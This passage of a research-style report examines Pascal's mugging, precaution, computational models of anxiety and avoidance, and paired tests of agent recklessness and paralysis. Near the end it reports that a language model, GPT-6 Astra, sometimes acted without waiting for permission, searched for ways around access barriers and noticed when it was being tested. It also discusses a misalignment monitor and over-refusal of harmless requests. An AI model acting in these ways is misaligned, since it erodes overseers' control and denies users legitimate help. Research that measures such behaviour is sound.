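A designer could easily apply the penalty in the wrong place. A gas leak is no less likely in a crowded city, although it would kill more people there. Hanson's argument implies that a random agent is unlikely to be in charge of a factory in such a city, but the robot can see where it is. If the designer reduces the weight of the leak itself, the robot will take more risks in cities than in deserts. The argument also applies less clearly to a threat against one agent's own long future, since such a threat doesn't involve a large group of other people.

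### Ignoring tiny probabilities

In 1714, Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested treating very small probabilities as zero. The philosophers Nicholas Smith and Bradley Monton have recently defended versions of this rule. If the threshold were one in a billion, Pascal in Bostrom's "Pascal's Mugging" would treat the probability that the mugger keeps his promise as zero, and so would keep his wallet.

The simplest version of the rule fails when every outcome is improbable. Alexander Pruss (2022) describes a game that pays a random whole number of dollars between −1 and some enormous N. The game is clearly worth playing, but the probability of each result is below the threshold, so the rule ignores them all. How finely the designer divides the possibilities also matters. This rule could miss the forty kinds of gas leak one by one, just as the guardrail could.

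Beckstead and Thomas propose a fix they call tail discounting. The agent ranks an action's possible outcomes from worst to best and ignores the extremes at both ends, up to a threshold probability, except to break ties. This handles Pruss's game and the forty leaks. But near the threshold, a tiny change in probability matters more than any change in the stakes. If the threshold is one in a million, the robot ignores a disaster of any size with a probability of 0.99 in a million, but at 1.01 in a million, a large enough disaster determines its decision.

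Smith's version may not stop a mugger. *In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2022) notes that Smith prefers to set the threshold below the probability of the least likely outcome whenever there are finitely many outcomes. This avoids some puzzles about infinite gambles, but an agent following it would still accept a single enormous finite promise.

People can exploit agents that ignore small probabilities, which Kosonen considers a serious difficulty. Suppose a robot ignores chances below 1 percent. A new machine has a one-in-four chance of arriving tomorrow, and it would carry a 2 percent risk of a fire costing 100. The robot has ordered a guard that removes the risk and costs 1 if the machine arrives. Today, the overall chance of fire is 0.5 percent, so the robot ignores it and pays 0.1 to cancel the order. If the machine arrives, the chance rises to 2 percent, and the robot pays another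 0.1 to restore the order. Whether or not the machine arrives, the robot ends up worse off than if it had kept the original order. It could avoid this guaranteed loss by sticking to the cancellation, but then it would run the machine without a guard if the machine arrived.

Small risks add up over time, so a threshold has to apply to the whole policy, not just to each action. This makes it much harder to keep strangers' claims below the threshold if the robot meets many strangers.

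Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* distinguishes small probabilities that come from a known process, such as the chance of twenty tails in a row, from those that express uncertainty about which model is right. Rounding down to zero seems more defensible in the second case. The robot can calculate the chance of twenty tails exactly, but it has no good way to tell whether a stranger's story deserves a weight of 10⁻⁶ or 10⁻⁹.

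### The case for fanaticism

Wilkinson defends fanaticism, the view that even the tiniest chance of a large enough gain is better than a modest gain for certain. He rejects the principle behind most people's judgment that Pascal should obviously keep the wallet. The corresponding view about losses is that it is worth accepting a sure loss to avoid even the tiniest chance of a large enough disaster.

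Beckstead and Thomas give a simple argument for it. On your deathbed, you have a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to trade it for a 99.9 percent chance of ten years. You accept, and he offers a hundred years at a probability 0.1 percent lower, and so on. Each trade seems excellent, but after 50,000 of them your chance of living is less than one in 10²¹. To avoid this result, you must either refuse one of the trades, however many more years it offers, or prefer each ticket to the one before without preferring the last to the first. Beckstead and Thomas call a person who makes every trade "reckless", but this report uses the word differently. When the possible outcomes are losses, such a person is likely to be what this report calls paralyzed.

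Rejecting fanaticism has other odd consequences. If total value has an upper limit, the value of saving a life today depends on how much good already exists, so someone deciding what to do might first have to find out how well people lived in ancient Egypt. Wilkinson defends this argument against later critics in *Egyptology and Fanaticism*. He also doubts that we should put much trust in our intuitions about tiny probabilities. In one experiment he cites, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence when its false-positive rate was 1 in 100 as when it was 1 in a million.

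But fanaticism leads to strange preferences too. In the St. Petersburg game, a player wins 2 units with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8 and so on, so the game's expected value is infinite. Whatever a fanatical player wins, they would rather trade it for another game. Beckstead and Thomas prove that every fanatical view leads to something similar, unless it violates the even more plausible principle that an option is at least as good as another if it turns out at least as well in every case.

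Neither side has a fully satisfactory theory. But these arguments take the probabilities as given, which matters for a designer. Beckstead and Thomas acknowledge that real cases with very high stakes raise doubts about whether someone is tricking us. A designer can accept fanaticism about honest gambles and still deny that a stranger's word makes a disaster more probable.

This doesn't help against a mugger who tells the truth. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, Balfour describes a mugger who asks for a free pint in a pub and argues, from plausible facts about the long-term future, that small everyday actions have a tiny chance of affecting the fate of humanity.

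### Opposite claims and precaution

The stranger's claim may cancel out, because giving up the crate might cause a disaster as well as prevent one. Let p be the probability that refusing causes the disaster and q the probability that complying does. The robot should then comply only if (p − q) × L is more than 0.01.

How well this works depends on L. With p at one in a million and L at 100,000, the robot refuses if q is at least 90 percent of p. With L at a billion, it refuses only if q is at least 99.999 percent of p. *Pascal's Muggle* argues that nothing makes the two probabilities balance so exactly. Even if they were equal beforehand, the stranger's statement would probably make one slightly higher than the other.

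A commenter on the original *Pascal's Mugging* points out that typing a random string of letters might also cause vast suffering in some unseen world, but nobody worries about it. Another replies that people do what they say they will more often than chance would predict. A third doubts this holds when the speaker has an obvious reason to lie. Assuming that such possibilities cancel out therefore seems reasonable for dangers nobody has evidence about, but less reliable once someone makes a specific claim.

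Opposite claims are a worse problem for an agent that ignores probabilities. If one plausible hypothesis predicts a fire when the robot keeps the crate and another predicts a fire when it gives the crate away, Bengio and colleagues' guardrail vetoes both actions. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein makes the same objection to strong versions of the precautionary principle, the rule that we should avoid actions that might cause serious harm even without proof that they will. He argues that every option carries risks, so the rule, applied consistently, forbids all of them, including doing nothing. The philosopher Neil Manson similarly argues that if the mere possibility of catastrophe justifies a precaution, the possibility that the precaution leads to catastrophe justifies not taking it.

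In practice, people who use such rules don't usually freeze. They notice some dangers and overlook others, so whoever draws their attention to a danger has a lot of influence over what they do. A robot that considers only the disasters people mention to it would be just as easy to steer. Its designer should require it to look for the dangers of taking a precaution as well as the dangers of not taking it, and to compare their probabilities.

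### Refusing to reward threats

If the robot gives in to one stranger, others will hear about it. If it gave a crate worth 0.01 to each of fifty strangers a day, it would lose 0.5 a day, which is everything the first production line earns. If the robot has a settled policy of never complying with threats, strangers have no reason to make them.

*Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* (2010) argues that such a policy solves Yudkowsky's version, in which the mugger threatens people. The policy doesn't solve Bostrom's version, in which the mugger offers a reward and the deal, if honest, would benefit both sides.

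The policy also works only if the danger depends on what other people expect the robot to do. A reputation for refusing doesn't make a gas leak less likely. A manipulator can exploit this by presenting a threat as a warning, such as saying that the crate contains unstable chemicals and offering to take it away. If a threat may well be real, refusing can also carry a large expected loss. At a probability of 0.5 and a loss of 1,000, the robot would accept an expected loss of 500 to save 0.01. The policy makes more sense for claims that nobody would bother to make to an agent known to refuse.

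### Telling a warning from a manipulation

The strength of a warning as evidence depends on how much more likely the speaker is to give it if it is true than if it is false. The size of the danger doesn't distinguish an honest warning from a manipulative one, because both may describe a catastrophe.

Suppose the robot gives a weight of one in a million to the crate being explosive, with a loss of 1,000 if it is explosive and stays. Moving it off the premises means a loss of 0.01. An engineer who inspects crates warns about 90 percent of the explosive ones and 1 percent of the harmless ones. The engineer's warning multiplies the odds by 90 and raises the expected loss of keeping the crate to about 0.09, so the robot should move it. A stranger who wants the crate would give the same warning about every explosive crate and 90 percent of harmless ones. The stranger's warning multiplies the odds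 by only 1.1 and leaves the expected loss at about 0.0011, so the robot should keep the crate.

The robot should therefore consider whether the speaker would gain if the robot complied, how accurate the speaker's earlier warnings were, and how the speaker could know about the danger. It can also ask whether the speaker would accept a different precaution. An engineer worried about an explosion should be content for the robot to move the crate to an empty field, but a thief would not.

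An imagined demonstration isn't evidence. In *Pascal's Muggle*, the mugger argues that since a gap in the sky would change the listener's mind, the listener can't already consider the claim too improbable to act on. The mugger concludes that even a minute probability would justify paying, because so many lives are at stake. Yudkowsky replies that the mugger has to actually produce the gap. If that happened, the listener should also reconsider the prior, because strong evidence for something assigned a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ suggests that the estimate was wrong. The robot would have good reason to call an engineer after a surprise like this.

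Designers can also limit how much any one source changes the robot's beliefs. In the crate example, a source has to multiply the odds by about 10 to change the decision. If the designer caps each source at a factor of 9, no single person can get the crate, but two independent warnings can multiply the odds by up to 81, which is enough. The cap has to be lower if the possible loss is higher. At a loss of 100,000, the original one-in-a-million weight is already enough to make the robot comply, so no cap on new evidence will help.

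The cap also weakens the engineer's warning, which would otherwise have been enough on its own. The robot can compensate by treating a single serious warning as a reason to check, for example by opening the crate remotely or asking a second engineer. A check barely inconveniences an honest speaker and denies a manipulator the quick compliance they want. When no check is possible, the designer can limit how much the robot gives up in response to unverified claims from each source. A single limit shared by all sources would be risky, because a manipulator could use it up before a real warning arrived.

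These limits work only if the robot can tell when reports come from the same source. Ten messages that repeat the same rumor should count as one source, and so should ten accounts run by the same person. Otherwise, a stranger whose first warning is not enough because of the cap can return under another name and supply the second.

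## Anxiety as an expectation of threat that avoidance protects

A fear can outlast whatever caused it. Someone once bitten by a dog may cross the street whenever another dog comes near. Nothing happens to them, but they would expect that whether the dog was dangerous or harmless, so they have no reason to change their mind. The robot that never presses its switch is in the same position.

According to Brown, a psychiatry researcher, the current view in cognitive behavioral therapy is that an excessive learned expectation of threat causes anxiety, avoidance maintains it, and deliberately facing the feared situation reduces it.

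*Safety Behaviours Preserve Threat Beliefs* (Lovibond et al., 2009) tested whether avoidance keeps people expecting a threat. Participants learned that certain colored signals came before an electric shock and that pressing a button prevented the shock. The experimenters then stopped giving shocks after one of the signals. Participants who no longer had the button soon stopped expecting a shock. Those who still had it kept pressing, and when the experimenters took it away, they still expected a shock and their skin still showed signs of fear. Pressing the button would have led to no shock whether or not one was coming, so the absence of a shock gave them no evidence that the signal had become safe.

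Avoidance can also protect a rule that is partly right. Suppose the robot gets a shock only from switches that are both red and humming. After a few shocks, it may conclude that all red switches are dangerous, avoid them all, and never find out that the quiet ones are safe. Rich and Gureckis (2018), in *The Limits of Learning*, call a false belief that survives long experience a "learning trap". This differs from the traps discussed so far because the agent could escape by trying what it avoids. Rich and Gureckis found that people often settled on such oversimplified rules, even with changes to the task that should have helped.

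### Five causes of the same behavior

An agent's avoidance alone doesn't show what it believes, because the cause could be a strong expectation of threat or the rigidity of that expectation. Suppose two robots both expect a switch to shock them on 25 percent of presses, one with a Beta(1, 3) prior and the other with a Beta(10, 30) prior. After ten safe presses, the first robot expects a shock on 7 percent of presses and the second on 20 percent. The first robot needs 16 safe presses in total to lower its estimate to 5 percent, and the second needs 160.

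An agent with an accurate belief can also stay away because it is averse to risk. Another agent may learn more from bad surprises than from good ones. *Depression as a disorder of distributional coding* (2025) explains that such a learner undervalues anything unpredictable. Suppose a lever pays 1 on 90 percent of pulls and 0 otherwise. An agent that learns equally fast from good and bad surprises comes to value a pull at about 0.9. One that learns five times as fast from disappointments values it at about 0.64, so it would prefer a guaranteed 0.7. The paper suggests that depressed mood may directly express such low estimates.

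Unequal learning rates and risk aversion may not be separate causes. Mahajan and Seymour (2026), in *Natural and engineered safe reinforcement learning*, review an experiment in which people who learned faster from bad surprises also took fewer risks. A model with unequal learning rates fitted their choices better than two alternatives did.

The remaining cause is low expected control, the belief that one will fail to cope when danger comes. The table lists observations that could help distinguish the five causes.

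| Cause | What would distinguish it |
|---|---|
| High threat prior | A few safe trials change the behavior |
| Rigid threat prior | Only many safe trials change it |
| Aversion to risk | The agent still avoids small risks when it knows the odds |
| Faster learning from bad surprises | The agent undervalues variable rewards but not fixed ones |
| Low expected control | The agent avoids situations that require good choices later |

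### Doubting one's own later choices

A person who expects to stop at red lights doesn't need to stay indoors to be safe from cars. Zorowitz, Momennejad and Daw (2020), in *Anxiety, Avoidance, and Sequential Evaluation*, argue that anxious people lose this protection because they don't trust themselves to avoid danger later. Their model uses the rule Gaskett tried in his cliff experiments, which mixes the best next action with the worst:

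Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) × [w max Q(s′, a′) + (1 − w) min Q(s′, a′)].

Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s, and the max and min are over the next actions a′. The agent expects to choose well from then on at w = 1, and to make the worst choice every time at w = 0. The expectation at w = 0 is false, because the agent takes the action with the highest value at each step.

Suppose the robot is walking down a passage to a machine worth 10. At every step it can go on, turn back for a reward of 0, or touch a live wire for a reward of −10. It has no reason to touch the wire, so with w = 1 and no discounting, going on is worth 10 everywhere. With w = 0.6, going on is still worth 10 at the last step, but one step earlier it is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. One step before that, it is worth 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 10 = −2.8, so the robot turns back. It therefore reaches the machine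 only if it starts within two steps of it.

Zorowitz and colleagues simulated several laboratory tasks with this rule. In one, a player earns a point for each pump of a balloon but loses those points if it bursts. Agents with lower w cash out earlier, as anxious people do, but a high threat prior or risk aversion would explain this equally well. A predator game by Fung and colleagues is more informative. More anxious players fled earlier from slow predators, where they would still have to decide when to run, but not from fast ones, which attacked at once. A high threat prior or risk aversion would presumably predict earlier escape from both.

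The model also offers a new explanation for why anxious people may reject a plan that starts with a large loss, even when a larger gain follows. Earlier researchers proposed that people stop thinking through such a plan once they see the loss. In the model, they consider the whole plan but doubt that they will make the choices needed to recover the loss. To test which explanation is right, Zorowitz and colleagues suggest changing only what comes after the loss. This should affect people's choices if they doubt themselves, but not if they have stopped thinking ahead.

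The paper also predicts, but does not test, that anxious people will care less about keeping their options open. People generally prefer an option that leads to a further choice, even when that choice brings no benefit, but someone who expects to choose badly should value the further choice less.

A diary study of anxiety patients, *Self-Efficacy Effects on Symptom Experiences in Daily Life and Early Treatment Success*, fits the idea that expected control matters. Patients were more likely to engage in avoidance when their anxiety was higher (odds ratio 1.54). They were less likely to do so if they had started with higher self-efficacy, or confidence in their ability to cope (odds ratio 0.53). But the link with self-efficacy is a correlation, and years of avoidance could also have lowered the patients' confidence.

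Other beliefs produce similar results in the model. A person may trust their own choices but think the world will respond unpredictably, or may be unsure whether they are already in danger. Zorowitz and colleagues point out that these beliefs require different treatments. They also say their model doesn't explain the compulsions of obsessive-compulsive disorder or the memory disturbances of post-traumatic stress.

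### Risk aversion, avoidance and worry

In *Peril, prudence and planning as risk, avoidance and worry*, Gagne and Dayan (2022) instead treat avoidance as the best policy for a risk-averse agent, one that maximizes the average over its worst outcomes (CVaR). They connect worry and rumination with offline planning, in which such an agent replays possible events in its mind without acting.

Their earlier paper *Catastrophe, Compounding & Consistency in Choice* (2021) shows how strongly this kind of risk aversion can affect behavior. Suppose an agent has to survive a series of steps to reach a reward of 1, with a 5 percent chance of dying at each. If it reapplies CVaR at every step with risk level α, it acts as if the chance of dying were multiplied by 1/α, as long as α is larger than the true chance. At α = 0.1, it acts as if the chance were 50 percent per step, so a reward four steps away is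 worth 0.06 to it, compared with 0.81 for a risk-neutral agent.

How cautious the agent is also depends on whether it applies CVaR at every step or once to the whole task. Gagne and Dayan simulated a walk past a lava pit, with some randomness in each move. An agent that applied CVaR at every step went as far from the lava as it could before crossing. An agent that applied it once, to the whole journey, took more risk at the start and then kept farther from the lava near the end. But Mahajan and Seymour mention early results from Sui and colleagues on the balloon task, in which the agent that judged the whole trial was the more risk-averse.

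Gagne and Dayan suggest that people may become extremely cautious by dividing a problem into many stages and judging each one separately, like the planner that applied CVaR at each stage of the ten-stage job. If so, encouraging someone to consider the whole sequence should make them less cautious.

In *Two steps to risk sensitivity* (2021), Gagne and Dayan applied these models to data from a common two-step decision task and found that many people were highly risk-averse. An experimenter who leaves risk aversion out of the analysis can mistake it for a low learning rate or a habit of repeating choices.

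### Timid and brave mice

Shen and Dayan (2025), in *Individual differences in tail risk sensitive exploration using Bayes-adaptive Markov decision processes*, combined a threat prior with risk aversion in a model fitted to the behavior of 26 mice. In an experiment by Akiti and colleagues (2022), the mice had encountered a new object in a familiar arena. The object was harmless and brought no reward. All the mice first approached it cautiously, keeping their tails behind them. Twelve "brave" mice later approached confidently, with their tails exposed, often at first and then less often. Five "intermediate" mice also became confident but didn't reduce the time they spent near the object. Nine "timid" mice never became confident.

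The model mouse stays for two, three or four turns on each visit and believes that a predator becomes likelier to notice it the longer it stays. The chance of detection on turn τ is

h(τ) = 1 − (1 − θ₂)(1 − θ₃) … (1 − θ_τ),

where θ₂, θ₃ and θ₄ are the risks that the successive turns add, each with its own Beta prior. If the mouse expects each to be 0.2, its estimates for turns two, three and four are 20, 36 and 49 percent. A safe two-turn visit lowers only θ₂. Even if many such visits reduced θ₂ to zero, the estimate for turn four would still be 36 percent.

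Curiosity motivates the mouse to approach the object. This curiosity declines during visits, faster when the mouse is confident, and slowly recovers. The mouse also applies a risk level α at every step.

For each animal, Shen and Dayan simulated many parameter combinations and kept those that best matched four or five summary statistics, such as the average length of visits and when the mouse became confident. The mean prior for θ₂ was similar in all groups, at 0.28 for timid mice, 0.26 for intermediate ones and 0.22 for brave ones. The groups differed more in their priors for longer stays, which were higher and less flexible in timid mice. Timid mice also had a lower α, which means they were more risk-averse.

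One brave mouse's estimate of the hazard fell almost to zero after ten visits. A timid mouse's estimate barely changed, because its prior was rigid and it always left after two turns. It lost its curiosity while it was still afraid. Shen and Dayan call this self-censoring. They predict that even the most timid mice would eventually become confident, since each visit provides a little evidence of safety, but the experiment was too short to test this.

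The model reproduces many details of the behavior, but it has nine adjustable parameters for each mouse, so a close match to four or five statistics is weak evidence that mice reason this way. It also can't reproduce the shorter visits that some mice made later. Akiti and colleagues explained their data without assuming that mice plan. In their account, each mouse starts with its own estimate of the threat and corrects it by trial and error.

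Shen and Dayan could not tell pessimistic priors from risk aversion, because their model could fit the same mouse with either a more pessimistic prior and little risk aversion or a milder prior and more risk aversion. The model matched the full range of behavior equally well when all the mice were risk-neutral and differed in their priors. It could not match that range with a single prior and different levels of risk aversion, because some mice became confident about three-turn visits but never tried four turns.

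The robot's switch shows why risk aversion and a pessimistic prior are hard to separate. A robot with a Beta(1, 19) prior expects the first press to be fatal with probability 5 percent. With α at 0.2, it acts as if the risk were five times as high, which is 5/(20 + n) after n safe presses. A risk-neutral robot with a Beta(5, 15) prior arrives at the same figure. If nothing else is random, the two robots will make the same choices for as long as they survive.

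A bad outcome that the robots survive would show the difference between them. If the eleventh press gave each robot a shock instead of killing it, the risk-averse robot would act as if the risk were 10/31, or 32 percent, while the risk-neutral one would estimate it at 6/31, or 19 percent. The mice never had such an experience, because there was no predator.

Nine other mice had seen the object before the experiment, and eight of them behaved like brave mice. As expected, their fitted priors were lower than those of brave mice that had never seen the object. But they seemed less risk-averse, which is odd if risk aversion is a stable trait. The fitting method may have counted part of a change in belief as a difference in temperament.

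Gambles with known odds can help to separate a high threat prior from other causes of caution in people, because the prior has no role when the odds are given. In these gambles, people with pathological anxiety take fewer risks than healthy people but are no more averse to losses. This suggests that anxiety involves more than a high threat prior.

### Mixed results in people

Anxious people often don't avoid more in the laboratory, as they should if they simply expected more threat. *Approach-avoidance reinforcement learning as a translational and computational model of anxiety-related avoidance* describes a task in which people could seek rewards at the risk of something unpleasant or choose a safer option. About 370 people took part in the first study and about 630 in a replication. Those with more symptoms of anxiety felt more anxious during the task but didn't avoid more. A general unwillingness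 to have unpleasant feelings correlated slightly with choices in the first sample (τ = −0.059), but not significantly in the replication (τ = −0.029, p = 0.286).

A small card-game experiment, *Avoidant decision making in social anxiety*, did find a lasting effect. In all five blocks of the game, people with higher trait anxiety made fewer advantageous choices from decks with angry faces. Self-reported social avoidance, which seems closer to the behavior in question, predicted choices only in the first block.

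*The role of anxiety and gender in anticipation and avoidance of naturalistic anxiety-provoking experiences* asked adolescents each morning what they were most worried about. Those who were more worried were more likely to try to avoid the event (p = 0.02), and this link was no stronger in adolescents with an anxiety diagnosis. Their predictions of how bad the event would be were fairly informative about how bad it was, but didn't predict avoidance (p = 0.33). This fits poorly with a model in which people avoid things because of the probability and severity of harm, unless "worry" mostly reflects probability.

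Citing a 2015 meta-analysis by Duits and colleagues, Brown adds that laboratory studies have not consistently found stronger fear learning in anxious people. In that analysis, the main differences were that patients feared the safe signal more than other people did during learning, and lost their fear of the dangerous signal more slowly after the shocks stopped.

These null results are evidence against the idea that anxious people avoid more in every situation, but weaker evidence against the idea that avoidance protects fear. In many of these tasks, people have to keep choosing and soon see what each option does, so a false belief is unlikely to last. Lovibond and colleagues tested the second idea more directly by controlling whether participants could avoid the shock.

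### Exposure therapy

In exposure therapy, the patient deliberately faces the feared situation, usually in steps, and sees what happens. Someone afraid of dogs might first watch one through a window, then stand near it, then pet it. The therapist arranges for the patient to get the evidence they missed by avoiding dogs. The patient also has to give up precautions such as holding a stick, or they may credit the stick for their safety.

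Carpenter and colleagues (2018) combined 41 trials that compared cognitive behavioral therapy with a placebo in 2,843 patients with anxiety and related disorders. The average effect on the main symptoms was 0.56 standard deviations, so a typical treated patient did better than about 71 percent of those who got a placebo. Treatments based mainly on exposure had somewhat larger effects than the others, but the difference was not statistically significant. The benefit of treatment is consistent with Shen and Dayan's model, which predicts that forced exposure would make timid mice confident sooner. However, the trials show only that the treatment works, not that it works by correcting a threat prior.

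Fear often returns after successful treatment. Zorowitz and colleagues suggest this is partly because correcting a belief doesn't immediately correct the values a person has already learned from it. Suppose an engineer persuades the robot in the passage that it will never touch the wire. If the robot relies on stored values and doesn't recalculate them, it still values setting out at −4, so it stays where it is. It has to walk the passage repeatedly before the correct values spread back to the start.

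Patients may also learn too narrow a lesson. Ten calm meetings with a dog in a clinic fit the belief that dogs are safe everywhere and the belief that they are safe only in clinics equally well. A patient who gave the second belief a high weight beforehand will still be afraid in the park. Patients therefore have a reason to practice in several places, as does a robot that has tested switches in only one building.

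### How far the comparison goes

Designed agents can develop similar patterns. *The Irrational Machine* (2025) describes a simulated agent that gathers food without knowing which pieces are poisonous. Its map adds a penalty to places associated with bad outcomes. The agent keeps taking a long detour to avoid a short corridor, which the paper calls a phobia. If the penalty rises sharply after a bad outcome and then fades, the agent may alternate between the two routes. This is only one simple simulation, and its designers built in the memory for risk.

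Mahajan and Seymour discuss designs with separate systems for reward and punishment, so that later rewards can't erase the memory of harm. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, a wheeled robot with this design learned early to avoid "pain", which later helped it reach its goals in mazes. The design makes sense where the harm is real, but it could make a false fear harder to correct.

Mahajan and Seymour also describe a model in which fear has a strong influence while outcomes are uncertain and a weaker one as they become predictable. If this influence fails to fade, it might produce the persistent avoidance seen in generalized anxiety. An agent built this way would have a related weakness, because it can't make an action's outcome more predictable if it never takes the action.

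Guardrails and mentors can act like the button in Lovibond's experiment. Suppose a safety system cuts the current whenever the robot presses a switch. A thousand presses without a fire provide no evidence that the switch is safe, because the system would have prevented any fire. The robot should record which precautions were active during each press. Otherwise it may treat protected presses as proof of safety and become reckless, or it may remain afraid because it never makes an unprotected press.

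The comparison fails when the danger is a true trap. A dog bite is painful, but most people recover and can use what they learned for the rest of their lives. For the robot with the longest planning horizon, a test with a permanent gain was worthwhile at any weight below 80 percent if the loss lasted one day, but only below 0.4 percent if the loss was permanent. So at the same level of fear, it can make sense to run the test in one case and refuse it in the other.

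Exposure therapy also depends on someone who already knows that the situation is reasonably safe. A therapist knows from the experience of millions of dog owners that most dogs don't bite. The patient usually knows this too and is still afraid, so the problem can't be only a lack of evidence. A robot with an unfamiliar switch may have the opposite problem, because it would believe good evidence that the switch is safe but nobody has any.

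Shen and Dayan suggest that a population may benefit from having some timid members, who can learn by watching the bold ones. Robots could share their records in the same way, but this helps only if a disaster stays confined to the robot that caused it.

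## Testing an agent for recklessness and paralysis

A tester who doesn't know what a switch does can't tell whether a robot that leaves it alone is careful or paralyzed. The tester needs both dangerous and harmless switches, because a test with only dangerous ones would give a perfect score to a robot that never touches anything, and a test with only harmless ones would favor a robot that presses everything. The two kinds should look the same to the robot until it presses or investigates them.

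### The paired test

1. Build two copies of each environment. In one, a certain action leads into a trap. In the other, the same action brings a gain.
2. Decide how the agent could safely find out which copy it is in. Some pairs might have a panel to open, others a mentor who knows the answer, and a few no safe evidence at all.
3. Run the agent in each copy separately, then reset both the environment and the agent's memory. Otherwise the agent may learn from the test that half of all switches are traps.
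4. In the trap copy, record how often the agent enters the trap. In the harmless copy, record how much of the available gain it forgoes. Record requests for help in both.
5. Repeat with other prior weights or levels of pessimism, and plot the two errors against each other.

Testers could pair the grid in which Cohen and colleagues tested Mentee with a copy of the same map that has no traps. Plotting both errors, recklessness and paralysis, extends the work of Bengio and colleagues, who counted deaths and rewards on their exploding slot machine. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, undoes every change to the files after each run, and testers can use the same method for the reset.

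In some pairs of worlds, such as Kosoy's mirrored worlds, the agent has no safe way to learn which world it is in. It acts the same way in both, so its rates of recklessness and paralysis always add up to about 100 percent, and the pair measures only its willingness to take a risk. When the agent can gather evidence safely, both rates can fall close to zero, and a lower sum means it is better at finding and using that evidence.

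Changing the prior reduces one kind of error but increases the other, which moves the agent along a curve. A better way of checking for danger reduces both, which moves the whole curve toward zero. If an update to the robot leads to fewer fires, plotting both kinds of error shows whether the robot has become better at recognizing danger or just does less.

### A worked example

This table gives invented error rates for 1,000 pairs in which the robot can inspect the wiring, but not perfectly. As before, a harmless press raises earnings from 0.5 to 0.9 a day, and a trap brings −100 a day. The last two columns give the average daily loss compared with a robot that always knows which switches are safe.

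| Prior weight on the trap | Trap entries (invented) | Gain forgone (invented) | Loss if 1% of real switches are traps | Loss if 0.01% are traps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 62% | 1% | 0.63 | 0.01 |
| 0.1% | 9% | 6% | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| 1% | 2% | 14% | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| 10% | 0.5% | 45% | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 50% | 0% | 97% | 0.38 | 0.39 |

In the third row, for example, the loss with 1 percent of traps is 0.01 × 0.02 × 100.5 + 0.99 × 0.14 × 0.4, or about 0.08. That row is the best if 1 percent of real switches are traps, and the first row is the best if only 0.01 percent are. The designer can't use the paired test to choose between them, because the tester decided how many traps it contained. The designer has to estimate how common and severe traps are from other sources.

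The test may also be too small when traps are very severe. At L = 10,000 and 1 percent of traps, the most cautious robot still loses 0.38 a day and the next most cautious loses 0.68. But 1,000 runs without a trap entry are consistent with a true entry rate of up to 0.3 percent, which would raise the most cautious robot's loss to 0.68 as well.

### Signs of each failure

A tester often has only the records of an agent's work and no matching copy to compare it with. Even then, some patterns in the records are suspicious.

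A reckless agent acts as confidently in new situations as in familiar ones and doesn't ask for help. A tester can compare how often the agent asks for help when it first encounters a machine with how often it asks on the hundredth encounter. If the two rates are the same and the stakes are high, the agent probably isn't keeping track of what it doesn't know.

An agent that asks for permission can still be reckless if it doesn't wait for the answer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes simulated hacking exercises in which the UK AI Security Institute tested the language model GPT-6 Astra. The model often asked for permission to take certain actions (81 percent), but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages (27 percent).

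One sign of paralysis is that an agent's requests for help don't become less frequent over time. The agents designed by Kosoy and by Cohen and Hutter ask for help less often as they learn. If a robot still asks about a switch after its mentor has pressed it safely a hundred times, it has probably learned too little from those presses. But asking at a steady rate may be reasonable in a factory that installs new machines every week.

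Refusing trials that the agent could easily undo is another sign of paralysis, especially if the agent plans far ahead. It may be treating every setback as a trap.

The tester can also check whether exaggerating an unsupported warning changes what the agent does. The agent first gets a task with a note warning of a danger, written by someone who couldn't know whether the danger is real. It then gets the same task with a note that describes a disaster a thousand times worse but offers no more evidence. If only the second note stops the agent, a stranger can control it by exaggerating.

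An agent that ignores all warnings would pass this check, so the test should include warnings that deserve attention. In one of OpenAI's tests, the model met a barrier, such as a message denying it access. Astra looked for a way around the barrier in 19 percent of runs, compared with 64 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

### The limits of a clean record

Suppose each trial has the same independent chance h of a catastrophe. The chance of n safe trials in a row is (1 − h)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−hn), which falls to 5 percent when h is ln(20)/n, or about 3/n. After n safe trials, a tester can therefore be 95 percent confident that h is below about 3/n. This limit is about 0.3 percent after a thousand safe trials and about one in a million after three million.

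A clean record is weak evidence about rare catastrophes. Suppose a designer wrongly gives zero weight to a catastrophe that happens, on average, once in 1,000 trials. The chance that 1,000 trials will pass without one is 37 percent, and that clean record would seem to confirm the designer's mistake. If the catastrophe happened once in 10,000 trials instead, the chance of a clean record would be 90 percent, so the record shifts the odds toward the lower rate by a factor of only 2.5.

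Only trials in which the agent took the risk count toward n. If the robot pressed the switch on 10 of 1,000 days, then n is 10, and the hazard per press could be as high as 26 percent.

A clean record can't show that a weight was too high either. If a designer gives a 1 percent weight to each of 1,000 unrelated dangers, about ten should turn out to be real, which the designer could check by counting. For weights of one in a million, the designer would need to count millions of dangers.

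OpenAI used Astra to replay 54,218 of its staff's coding tasks with simulated tools. Its monitor gave none the highest severity rating, which applies to actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan. By the 3/n rule, the true rate is probably below one in 18,000, which would still allow up to 55 such ratings a day across a million daily tasks. This limit covers only similar tasks and behavior the monitor can detect. Astra's written reasoning showed awareness that it might be in a test in 9.6 percent of runs, compared with 2.8 percent for Sol. Six days after publishing the results, OpenAI added a note that observing no failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

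### Needless refusals by language models

A language model has no explicit prior weight on traps that a tester could read, so testers can compare only its behavior. The usual measure of excessive caution is over-refusal, which means declining harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", a question about stopping a computer program.

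XSTest (2023) was an early paired test, with 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones that resemble them. OR-Bench followed in 2024 with about 80,000 harmless prompts that seem harmful. On OR-Bench, *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found over-refusal rates from 0.26 to 40.70 percent across 21 models. The model with the highest rate, Airavata, still complied with 11.70 percent of harmful requests. Another model refused to help with a website because the site would feature debatable content.

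*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) offers an explanation. Developers train models on harmful requests paired with refusals, and the models learn to react to harmless wording that happens to appear in those requests. The robot that came to avoid all red switches made a similar mistake.

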